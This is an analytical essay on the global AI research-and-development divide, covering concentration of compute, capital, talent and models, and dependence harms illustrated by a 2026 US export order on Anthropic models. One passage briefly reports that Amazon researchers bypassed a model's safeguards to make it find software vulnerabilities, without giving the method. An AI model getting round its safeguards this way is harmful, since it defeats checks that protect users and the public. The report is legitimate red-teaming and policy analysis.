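# The global AI R&D divide as a systemic risk

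## The claim in the International AI Safety Report

The global AI R&D divide is the gap between regions in artificial intelligence (AI) research and development. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable AI models, and people elsewhere use, adapt or pay for what those companies make. Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed this gap among the "systemic risks" of AI, along with labour market disruption and environmental damage. This classification implies both that development is concentrated and that the concentration harms the countries left out, and the second claim needs its own evidence.

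### The Report and its vocabulary

The Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support an international scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the Report, and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran the secretariat together with Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 governments, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The writers kept full discretion over the text, and nominating a panel member did not mean that a government endorsed it. The Report recommends no policies. It synthesises existing research, so its measurements of the divide come from other people's work.

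The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Building and running them takes compute, which is computing power from specialised chips in data centres. Developers use compute first for training, when a model learns from large amounts of data, and then for inference, when the finished model runs for its users. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can download, run and adapt these open-weight models, but usually can't rebuild them from scratch.

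In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's team sorted the risks of AI into three classes. Malicious use covers deliberate harm done with AI, for instance through fraud or cyberattacks. Malfunction covers unintended harm, such as harm from false medical advice. Systemic risk covers harm to society from developing and deploying AI, beyond what any individual model can do. The R&D divide is one of six systemic risks. The others concern jobs, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

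### The argument in steps

Section 2.3.2 of the Report defines the AI R&D divide as "the disparity in AI research and development across different geographic regions". It attributes the divide partly to an unequal distribution of computing power, talent, money and infrastructure.

1. Development costs are rising. The cost of training state-of-the-art models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and a leading model needed expensive chips by the thousand.
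2. Countries hold very unequal shares of what development requires. Large technology companies buy most of the advanced chips, elite researchers gather in the United States and China, and some poorer countries still lack dependable electricity and internet networks.
3. Few countries can therefore build general-purpose AI. The United States alone produced most of the notable models of 2023, and the writers knew of no company in a low- or middle-income country (LMIC) that could bear the expense by itself.
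4. Everyone else comes to depend on the builders. Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model work with open-weight models from abroad, which tend to handle non-Western languages less accurately because the training data contain little of them. Copyright and privacy restrictions limit what they can do with those models. They need foreign partners to get compute and to publish in leading venues, and foreign institutions to advance their careers, so talent drains towards the places that already have it.
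5. Existing inequalities between countries grow.

The fourth step feeds back into the second, because each researcher who emigrates worsens the shortage at home. This feedback would turn a head start into a lasting divide.

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "LMICs" loosely in section 2.3.2 for the countries left behind. China was still a middle-income country when the Report appeared, by the World Bank income threshold in the Report's glossary, but the Report treats it throughout as one of the two leaders. "LMICs" in that section therefore has to mean LMICs other than China.

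### How firmly the writers put each step

The International AI Safety Report states the first three steps of its argument as facts and cites measurements. Costs have risen, compute and talent are unevenly spread, and a few countries produce most of the models. The report concludes from rising costs that a further widening of the divide "appears likely", but it also notes rapid growth in India's pool of skilled AI workers.

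The International AI Safety Report is inconsistent in how firmly it links the divide to dependence. The summary box at the head of section 2.3.2 states as a present fact that the disparity exposes many low- and middle-income countries to risks of dependency. A page later, the uneven distribution of resources only "could expose" them, and in the executive summary the divide "has the potential to increase" much of the world's dependence on a small set of countries. The Report consistently hedges its claim about inequality, saying that the divide "could exacerbate" it and, in the executive summary, attributing that expectation to "some experts". The Report's glossary defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but section 2.3.2 estimates neither for the harms it describes.

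One harm in the section does rest on direct research. "Ghost work" is the mostly hidden labour of people who label data, filter content and rate model outputs, often in poorer countries and on insecure contracts. The International AI Safety Report cites studies that found heavy workloads, erratic hours and exposure to graphic material that can lead to post-traumatic stress. But firms send this work abroad because wages are lower there, and they would still have that motive if frontier laboratories were spread evenly across the continents. The section's best-documented harm therefore depends less than the others on where R&D takes place.

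The evidence on compute also only partly fits the definition, which concerns regions. The report found unequal access "most apparent" between large AI companies and academic laboratories. A professor at an American university may be unable to afford a large cluster despite working in a region with an advantage in compute.

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges several gaps in the evidence, beginning with the lack of evidence on remedies. The usual metrics count papers in top journals and conferences, which publish in English and exclude many researchers from poorer countries through visa rules and fees, so the counts may miss work done there. Data on university AI courses in LMICs are scarce, especially for courses in other languages. Older inequalities in internet access also contribute to the effects of the R&D divide, which makes it hard to isolate what general-purpose AI adds.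 The report does not list the lack of evidence on how much dependence or inequality the concentration has produced, although this gap matters most to the claim.

### Three things the divide is not

The digital divide is the disparity in access to information and communication technology, especially the internet. It contributes to the R&D divide because training large models requires reliable power and networks. Closing the digital divide would not be enough to close the R&D divide, because a country can have nearly every household online and still have no developer of general-purpose AI.

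Unequal use of AI differs from unequal development, because a country can use AI widely without building its own models. In the Report's second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had the highest rates of use, with more than half of working-age people using AI tools, although neither country rivals the United States or China as a developer. Writers on the subject often shift from one kind of inequality to the other. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, opens with the concentration of AI resources in a few developed economies and large corporations, then turns to indices of how prepared governments and economies are for AI. Those indices measure a country's ability to adopt and govern AI more than whether anyone there develops it.

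The next risk in the Report, market concentration and single points of failure, is the most similar to the R&D divide. In a concentrated market, a few companies dominate because entry is expensive, because a large firm spreads its development costs over more customers, and because data from those customers improve its next model. A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown disrupts the whole system. For example, if hospitals and banks all relied on one model, a bug in it could hit them at the same moment. The cost of development contributes to both of these risks and to the R&D divide, but the divide can exist without market concentration and vice versa. If ten rival firms of equal size all had their laboratories in California, the market would be competitive and the R&D divide as wide as ever. If three firms dominated the world market from Lagos, São Paulo and Jakarta, R&D would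 be spread over three continents, but a flaw in one firm's model could still disrupt banks in dozens of countries. The mitigations that the Report discusses for single points of failure, such as technical standards and audits, would do little for a country that has no developers.

Single points of failure are also "systemic" in the financial sense, which usually describes failures that spread, as when one bank collapses and its creditors cannot pay their own debts. The May 2024 interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), gives an example in which several banks rely on one model, make similar choices and destabilise the market together. Harm from the R&D divide does not have to spread like that. A country could fall behind slowly for twenty years without a crash, and the harm would still be systemic in the Report's sense because it falls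 on a whole society. The Report's glossary notes that the European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

Broader categories can hide these distinctions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (repeated rounds of structured polling) of 272 experts, includes a risk called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Comments in the study range from the weight of ten companies in the American stock market to the vulnerability of the global South. The category is so broad that expert opinion on it cannot be treated as a judgment about the R&D divide.

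### The claim from 2024 to 2026

The interim edition, written by 75 experts, had a section called "Global AI divide" that covered more topics than later editions did under that name. It discussed the barriers that stop some countries from benefiting from AI at all, including dependence on richer countries, which it treated as a cause of the divide rather than a result. It also covered the worry that systems used worldwide mainly reflect the values of large Western corporations, and the harm to the climate from ever larger models. The executive summary described market concentration as "resulting" from the divide. In a closing note, Bengio wrote that the divide prevents people from enjoying the benefits of AI equally and that he wanted the next edition to cover it in more detail.

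The January 2025 edition treated the divide in more detail and narrowed the title from "AI divide" to "AI R&D divide". The section dropped its passages on Western values and climate, and it treated dependence as the central harm instead of one of the causes. The narrower claim is easier to test, since one can count models and chips. It is also some way from Bengio's original concern, because people can benefit from technology developed in another country.

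The second edition, of February 2026, has no section on the divide. Bengio and colleagues explained that they had narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis most useful. They left broader social impacts to other assessments, including one by a new United Nations panel. Only two systemic risks have their own sections, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. The reasons given for narrowing the scope have no bearing on whether the claim about the divide is true. The working definition of systemic risk also changed slightly. The 2025 glossary covers AI "development and deployment", while the 2026 definition mentions only widespread deployment, which fits a disparity in development less well. This difference deserves little weight, since the 2025 executive summary also mentioned only deployment,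 and Bengio and colleagues did not cite the definition as a reason for leaving out the divide.

Parts of the 2025 argument remain in the 2026 report. The cost of building a leading system from scratch had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. High-income countries with skilled workforces and strong infrastructure were likely to benefit sooner, and one study estimated that the effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Automation might also remove the reason to send services work abroad, closing a route by which poorer countries have developed. These forecasts concern who uses AI and whose work it replaces, so they support the fifth step of the 2025 argument without relying on the R&D divide. The evidence on language bears more directly on the claim. In one test, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the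 United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

Other findings in the same edition are evidence against the first step. Developers can now train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) and split training between many sites. Both techniques reduce the need for large central data centres and let groups with fewer resources build capable systems. But distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, and someone who can afford to train that model must still do so.

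The United Nations took up the subject in July 2026 in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Three of the eight headings in the report's main chapter on evidence cover who builds frontier models, how unevenly inputs and outcomes are distributed, and who has the capacity to influence development. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025, by resolution 79/325, to set out where scientists agree and disagree about AI without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

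The panel's language on dependence is firmer than the 2025 edition's. Its members wrote, without the qualifier "could", that concentration leaves "most Member States dependent on systems they cannot build". They included many advanced economies among the countries that lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They remained cautious about inequality, writing that the disparity "may even reinforce" existing inequality. They also wrote that concentrated capabilities could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability, a political harm that section 2.3.2 does not mention.

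Agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it looks because, besides Bengio, at least four members of the panel (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) had contributed to the 2025 Report.

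## How computing power, money and researchers became concentrated

The first three steps of the 2025 Report's argument concern chips, money, researchers and finished models. Analysts can count all of these, but every count leaves something out, and some of the best-known figures seem to contradict each other.

### Compute by location, owner and user

According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was located in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that five American hyperscalers, or large cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a share that had fallen over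 time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The two American figures are close partly by coincidence. Hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, so some of their 71% is outside the United States. The 75% can include clusters in the country that belong to other companies, such as xAI.

The Chinese figures are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, so the difference between owner and location can explain little of the gap between 15% and 5%. Coverage probably explains more. The panel's figure includes only large clusters that someone has identified, while Epoch AI starts from estimates of worldwide chip sales and leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is too small to close the gap. The researchers Grunewald and Fist estimated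 that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, whereas 5% of the world total is roughly a million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's unit, equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip).

Neither measure shows who uses the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so they barely appear in the ownership figures. A company in Nairobi can rent chips too, and Epoch AI would count them as the cloud provider's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half. Much of the rest seems to go to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

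Location still matters because a government can enforce its rules most easily on machines inside its borders. For this reason Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where customers could rent AI chips. In October 2023 they went through the websites of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, and recorded which Nvidia chips each of 187 "cloud regions" offered. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres near one city. They then sorted countries into three groups:

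- The "Compute North" had chips suited to training large models. It included the United States, China and 15 other countries and territories, among them Japan, the United Kingdom and India.
- The "Compute South" had only an older chip, the V100 of 2017, which is adequate for inference but slow for training. Its 13 members included Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
- The "Compute Desert" had no AI chips for rent from these providers. Most countries were in this group, including nearly all the poorest.

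The census counts regions rather than chips, so it ranks China, with 27 regions, above the United States, with 22. It also leaves out Google's own chips, private clusters and government machines. It places Finland in the Compute Desert, although Finland hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 graphics processors. It places Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, in the Compute South. The census is three years old, but the broad picture had changed little by 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that 32 countries hosted data centres for advanced AI and more than 150 had none.

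Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts about why the newest chips are less widespread than older ones. The first large group of developers training big models emerged in the United States, so cloud providers put their best chips there. Developers elsewhere could send training jobs to America with little loss of speed, which gave providers less reason to build training centres in other countries. Distance matters more for inference, because a voice assistant responds slowly if the server is far away, so the older chips used for inference spread more widely. If this explanation is right, the newest chips will not reach everyone just because time passes. However, the researchers could not rule out the simpler possibility that new chips take a few years to spread.

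### Chips and export controls

The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated too, but in a different set of countries. ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of them. The UN panel listed all three as holding at least 80% of their markets. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives Nvidia a lower share, a little over 60% of total AI compute. The figures may differ because the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres count towards total compute but may not count as part of the chip market.

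The United States has most of the computing power but depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the chips, although TSMC began production at an expanded American site in 2025. South Korea also has a strong position because two of the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean. Newcomers at any stage of the chip supply chain need decades of expertise and a lot of capital.

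The American government has used its position in this chain against China. Its export controls barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits, and the government soon extended the controls to them. In their census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found no H100, A800 or H800 for rent in mainland China. The government later tightened controls on the H20, another chip for the Chinese market, and official Nvidia exports to China paused. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, and Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more advanced H200.

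China's small share of the world's compute is thus partly the result of American policy. The 2025 Report starts from rising costs, but a rich country can still lack chips if another government restricts their export. Cost and early demand are more plausible reasons for the older chips in Brazil and South Africa, which export controls do not explain.

### Capital

In an example from the 2025 Report, a developer buys 10,000 advanced chips at $20,000 to $30,000 each, spending $200 million to $300 million before paying for buildings, power or staff. Leading developers now work on a much larger scale. At the end of 2025, xAI's two main data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100 chips. That many chips would cost $11 billion to $16.5 billion at the Report's prices, but xAI probably paid less because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

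Staying at the frontier costs far more than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build one leading system. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion, according to the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's report. About half of OpenAI's spending went on research and development, which includes experiments and unreleased models as well as final training runs. A country that could afford one training run might still be unable to afford the years of research around it.

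Private investment is even more concentrated than compute. AI companies in the United States attracted $285.9 billion in 2025, or 83% of the world total. China came second with $12.4 billion, followed by the United Kingdom with $5.9 billion, France with $4.4 billion and Canada with $4.3 billion. India received $4.1 billion. Much of the money went to a few companies. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round was more than three times China's total. California received about $218 billion, more than all countries outside the United States combined.

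These figures cover venture capital and similar private funding, so they leave out Chinese state funding and what the hyperscalers spend from their own profits. Government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to invest in favoured industries, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres, including spending by the hyperscalers, to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Including Chinese state funding would narrow the American lead over China, while including the hyperscalers' spending would probably widen the American lead over other countries.

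### Researchers

The data on researchers are weaker than those on computing power and money. Stanford HAI counted AI authors and inventors in 2025 from their papers, published data and models, using a dataset that leaves out China. The United States had 220,520, India 50,460, Germany 48,520 and the United Kingdom 34,370. Switzerland and Singapore each had about 110 for every 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States and fewer than four in India, which has more than 1.4 billion people.

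National totals of AI workers give an ordinary developer the same weight as someone who runs a frontier laboratory. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* covered only top-tier researchers and defined their country of origin as the one where they took their first degree. In its 2023 update, people of American and Chinese origin made up 75% of the top-tier researchers at American institutions, up from 58% in 2019. The United States was also by far the most common workplace for the top 2%. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, still found American strength in AI "built on Chinese talent". China therefore trains many of the people behind the American lead, which national totals don't show.

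India has the second-largest pool of AI authors and inventors in Stanford's data, and AI workers more than doubled as a share of its LinkedIn members between 2019 and 2025. It also had the largest net outflow of AI authors and inventors among the countries in the data, an average of 16.9 in 2025. If that is a monthly average, as the chart suggests, India lost about 200 people that year, less than half of one percent of its pool and a much smaller loss than "brain drain" implies. But the figure does not show who left, and losing a few dozen people able to lead a laboratory could matter more than losing thousands of others.

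### Two countries and the rest

The usual measure of output is the number of notable models. Epoch AI selects these by hand, using criteria such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. The UN panel counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Stanford HAI, using the February 2026 list, counted 50 from the United States and 30 from China out of 95. The counts may differ because Epoch AI keeps adding models to past years, but the shares are nearly the same. A model with authors in two countries can count for both.

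The 2025 Report put the American share of models in 2023 at 56%. Fudan University's summary of Stanford's figures lists 61 American models and 15 Chinese ones for that year. If 61 models were 56% of the total, the total was about 109.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | United Nations |
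| Private AI investment, 2025 | 83% | 4% | 13% | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 55% | 33% | 12% | United Nations |
| Notable models, 2023 (approximate) | 56% | 14% | 30% | 2025 Report and Fudan University |

The American share of notable models barely changed in two years, while China's more than doubled and the share of all other countries fell from about 30% to 12%. The exact size of that fall is uncertain because Epoch AI revises its list, but a few late additions could not explain a fall this large. The remaining countries have few developers of notable models. South Korea came third in Stanford's count with five models, four of them made by LG.

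The United States and China now lead the rest of the world in both the output and the quality of their models. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). But the United States is far ahead of every other country, including China, in private investment and ownership of compute. Chinese developers have come close to the American frontier with a small fraction of the hardware, so a country's share of compute is a poor guide to how good its best model will be.

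Counting countries can also make the field look broader than it is. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 models in Stanford's count, while universities working alone released one.

### What could widen or narrow the gap

AI companies use their revenue to pay for compute, which helps them build models that earn more revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing power from xAI. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total compute roughly tripled each year. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and that these growth rates continue. The two companies would then have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doubts that this pace can last unless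 AI greatly speeds up economic growth, because spending on data centres is already so high. Competition for chips has pushed up the price of renting them by about 30% in 2026, and a university in Ghana has to pay that higher price without comparable revenue.

The 2025 Report also described researchers moving to where the compute is, but recent migration data do not fit this well. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone, while American hyperscalers were increasing their share of the world's compute. Immigration policy may be masking the effect of compute, and people can work for an American laboratory without moving to America. But if compute were the main reason researchers move abroad, that number should have risen.

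In a third loop, companies use their models to help develop better ones. The UN panel wrote that access to frontier models is increasingly important for producing the next generation. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, and a company can use its newest model for both before anyone outside has access to it. Its advantage over rivals depends on how long that head start lasts and on whether outsiders can later get the same model without restrictions. This loop could make compute more valuable relative to people, because a company with spare chips could run thousands of AI systems as researchers at once. A country like India, with many engineers and few chips, would then lose some of its advantage.

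Distillation counters this concentration. By training on a stronger model's outputs, a developer can skip much of the research that went into that model and catch up sooner. Open-weight models also help developers catch up, and Epoch AI judges that those from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are not far behind the best closed models. Better training data can also make up for some of the missing compute. An Olmo 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, scored 78% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 93% for xAI's Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger.

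The number of notable models from outside the United States and China fell from about 33 in 2023 to 13 in 2025, which suggests that these methods are not opening the frontier to more countries. The list of notable models may miss part of the effect, since it favours models that advance the state of the art or attract many citations. For example, a team in Kampala could do useful work adapting an open-weight model to Luganda without its model being listed.

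## How concentration could cause dependence, unequal benefits and lack of influence

American and Chinese companies build most leading AI models. This concentration could harm people in countries such as Kenya and Portugal in three ways. A supplier or its government could cut off a service they rely on, or change its price or terms. Most of the gains from AI could go to countries that are already rich. Companies and governments elsewhere could decide how AI works without consulting anyone in Kenya or Portugal. Concentration does not by itself cause these harms, and a country can be exposed to one but safe from another, so each needs its own evidence.

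### Dependence on a supplier and its government

Most people use a leading model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The model stays on computers the supplier controls. The supplier can change the terms or stop the service at any time, and a government with authority over the supplier can order it to do so, as the American government did in June 2026.

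On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of either model. This included giving access to any foreign national, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

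The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept running, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described a suspension for "non-US users", which matches who the order covered but not who lost access. However, Americans and foreigners were treated differently when access returned.

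| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves a list of US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts controls | International partners still waiting |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions were on the approved list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's announcement of 1 July did not specify whether every international partner had regained access to Mythos 5. Customers also had no say in the terms on which Fable 5 returned. For a week, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance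 on it, and after that they needed usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

The government's legal power to do this again is uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel to treat access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's interpretation stands, it could apply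 the same reasoning to almost any American AI service with foreign users.

The June episode shows that a government can cut off a leading model worldwide within hours. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cutoff causes. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few organisations could have relied on it, and they could return to the models they had used the week before. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities but did not quantify the damage.

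Customers can switch to other models. Anthropic found that several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. But switching helps less when the same government has authority over the alternatives. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so a bank in Lisbon that had left Anthropic for OpenAI's latest model would have met the same obstacle. If the developers of the best models were spread over six countries, one government's order would affect fewer of them.

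Bengio's 2025 Report described dependence as a risk for low- and middle-income countries, but wealth gave little protection, and France and Japan were in much the same position as Kenya. The order came just before a summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset" about unequal access to American models.

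China's government has proposed a different kind of control in a draft of 16 October 2026, which lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft exempts access through APIs, websites, apps and online software services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are both above that size. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the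 day the draft appeared.

Under these rules, a company in Jakarta could keep using a Chinese model through an API, whereas in June it would have lost Fable 5. It might find it harder to obtain a very large new model to run on its own machines, even though doing so would protect it from a later cut-off. The draft therefore allows API access, which a supplier can revoke, while tightening control over models that companies could keep running themselves. The API exemption is also a policy choice that could change. AsiaOne noted that in July Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models.

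### Unequal benefits

The United Nations panel describes a chain of five stages from AI to its economic effects:

1. Technology determines what is possible.
2. Access, through infrastructure, cloud services and APIs, determines who could use it.
3. Adoption means fitting AI into real work, which takes skills, usable data and new routines.
4. Diffusion is the uneven spread of AI across firms, sectors and countries.
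5. Economic outcomes, such as higher productivity or lost jobs, come last.

A hospital in Malawi can use an AI model once it has an internet connection and a subscription, but it benefits only when nurses know when to trust the model and have somewhere to send the patients it flags. The panel's best example of access leading to benefits comes from India, where AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved thousands of people's sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat them.

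The location of research and development matters most at the two ends of this chain, because developers decide what the technology does well and their owners collect the profits. Adoption, in the middle, depends more on electricity, schooling and management, which were unequal long before chatbots existed. A quarter of the world's people are still offline. The panel found that adoption in the global South lags far behind the North, but that gap can't be separated from these older inequalities, and the R&D divide may explain little of it. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead the world in AI use, though neither is a leading developer.

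Developers' choices are easiest to see in language coverage. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have the data and the social and digital conditions developers need to include them properly, so lack of data doesn't explain every omission. The gap affects safety as well as usefulness. The panel reported that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse, such as a scam in an East African language that exploits mobile money (payments by phone).

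This link between development and harm has been observed, but its cause is less certain. A laboratory in Nairobi would still have far less written Luo than English to train on, and it might also concentrate on English if most of its customers used it. A Californian company can improve its coverage of Luo by hiring Luo speakers, but if it earns most of its revenue in English, it has less reason to do so than a Kenyan company. Local development would therefore probably help somewhat.

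Data labelling, part of the "ghost work" described in the 2025 Report, already takes place in poorer countries. The harm it can do to workers is well documented, but it also brings wages to places with few other technology jobs. Its effect on national incomes is not well documented. To show that it widens the gap between countries, researchers would have to compare those wages with the value that the labels add for foreign developers, and with the work people would otherwise have done. The UN panel listed data collection and annotation among the parts of the supply chain whose full effects need further investigation.

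Estimates of income gaps are projections that depend heavily on the size of the total gains from AI, and forecasts of those gains vary widely. In conservative forecasts, AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. In intermediate forecasts, economic output is 5% to 7% higher after a decade. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

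The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report includes an estimate that growth could rise more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. That estimate alone isn't enough to tell how much the income gap between countries would widen, which also depends on the size of the increases. Suppose average incomes are $50,000 in a rich country and $1,000 in a poor one, a ratio of 50 to 1. If AI raises them by 2% and 1%, the ratio rises only slightly, to 50.5 to 1. If it raises them by 100% and 50%, the ratio rises to almost 67 to 1.

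Such estimates also provide little evidence about the effects of where AI R&D happens. The International Monetary Fund found that emerging and developing economies have fewer jobs exposed to AI and are less digitally prepared for it. Both reduce the expected gains, and lower exposure also means fewer jobs are at risk, but neither depends on where AI developers are. Most studies of AI's economic effects cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, while two thirds of the world's workers live outside rich countries.

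Concentration could cause unequal benefits more directly through profits. The panel wrote that companies in concentrated markets can charge more than competition would allow, and that firms outside the AI industry end up paying these higher prices. If AI also shifts income from workers to owners of capital, governments that rely on taxing wages will lose revenue, which would hurt countries with no AI companies to tax instead. But some of the profits can go to shareholders outside the countries where AI companies are based, and so far competition has very quickly lowered the price of a given level of AI performance.

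### Whether access is enough

Falling prices are the best reason to doubt that the R&D divide does much harm. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today would cost about half a cent in two years. Some prices have fallen even faster. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Within 18 months, it cost 0.04 cents.

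Countries have also long gained from technologies invented and made elsewhere, such as the turbines that power their electric lights. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use its predictions. Studies in Kenya found better outcomes when health workers had AI support in English. A government with a limited budget might do more good by training nurses to use such tools than by paying for its own model.

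This argument is right for many purposes. A student who needs help with algebra loses little by using last year's model, and if one supplier withdraws, there will usually be another. But low prices do not give a country control, and Fable 5 would still have been unavailable in June if it had cost a tenth as much.

Epoch AI's figure also measures the price of a fixed level of performance, while the best level keeps rising. Being a year behind matters most when people compete, as attackers and defenders do in cybersecurity. In April 2026 AI developers gave selected organisations early access to models that could find software flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Firefox users everywhere gained from those fixes, including those in countries where nobody had access to the model. But a bank in Bogotá that runs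 its own payment software would have got no such help, and would have had to find and fix its own flaws before attackers obtained a similar model.

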